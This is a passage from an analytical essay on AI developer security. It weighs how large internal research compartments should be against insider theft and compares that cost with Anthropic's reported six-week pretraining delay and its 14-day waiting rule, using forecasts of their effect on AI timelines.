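Four large compartments are slightly better than twenty small ones against a single insider. With small compartments, the developer loses a smaller share of its progress, but it also makes less progress in the first place. Small compartments are better against two or more insiders. A developer that assumes a breach usually doesn't know how many insiders there are, and an intruder in the network may control several accounts at once. The case for small compartments therefore gets stronger as the developer assumes a more extensive breach.

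However, a capable rival also does its own research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for only weeks before someone else finds them, while others may stay valuable for years. If the rival independently finds half of what it could not steal, the four compartments keep only about 4.2 months of progress from a thief with one insider, instead of 8.3. The developer still loses 0.9 months.

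A developer slowed by need-to-know rules loses ground, by the full amount of the slowdown, to competitors that steal nothing. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models from several companies in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. That puts the tenth model about 4.4 months behind the first. A developer that loses 0.9 months a year to need-to-know rules might keep its place among those models. One that loses 3.6 months could fall from the top to near the bottom of the list within a year, unless its competitors adopted similar rules.

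A few large compartments therefore look like the best starting point for a company mainly worried about a foreign intelligence service. The company loses little if the threat turns out smaller than feared. If it finds evidence of several insiders, it can subdivide the compartments around its most valuable work.

### The price of a six-week delay

A recent delay at Anthropic gives a sense of scale. In November 2026, the company announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It mainly wanted time to improve the protection of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends. The delay was not a test of internal walls. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic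 would extend the delay if necessary.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the company lost less than six weeks of work.

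The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic delayed one training run, but its researchers could keep finding better methods in the meantime.

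Internal walls don't change the training schedule, but they slow research for as long as they last. In the estimates above, a developer loses about four weeks of progress a year with four large compartments and about 16 with twenty small ones. If Anthropic had stopped all research for six weeks, the slowdown factor for that year would have been 52 ÷ 46, or 1.13, somewhat more than with the four compartments. A company that can tolerate a single six-week pause in a training run may not be able to tolerate losing four weeks of research every year.

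A rule that applies to each new model is a closer comparison. Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland reports that keeping this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The 60-day wait doesn't cause a longer delay because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

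In these forecasts, the final delay is at least about twice as long as a single wait, because each late model makes the next one late. Walls could have a similar effect. If they slow the research that produces better AI agents, those agents arrive later and have less time to speed up later work. The loss of four weeks in the first year could then grow in later years, even if the rules stayed the same. The forecasts can't show how large this effect would be, because they depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development and none of them includes internal walls.
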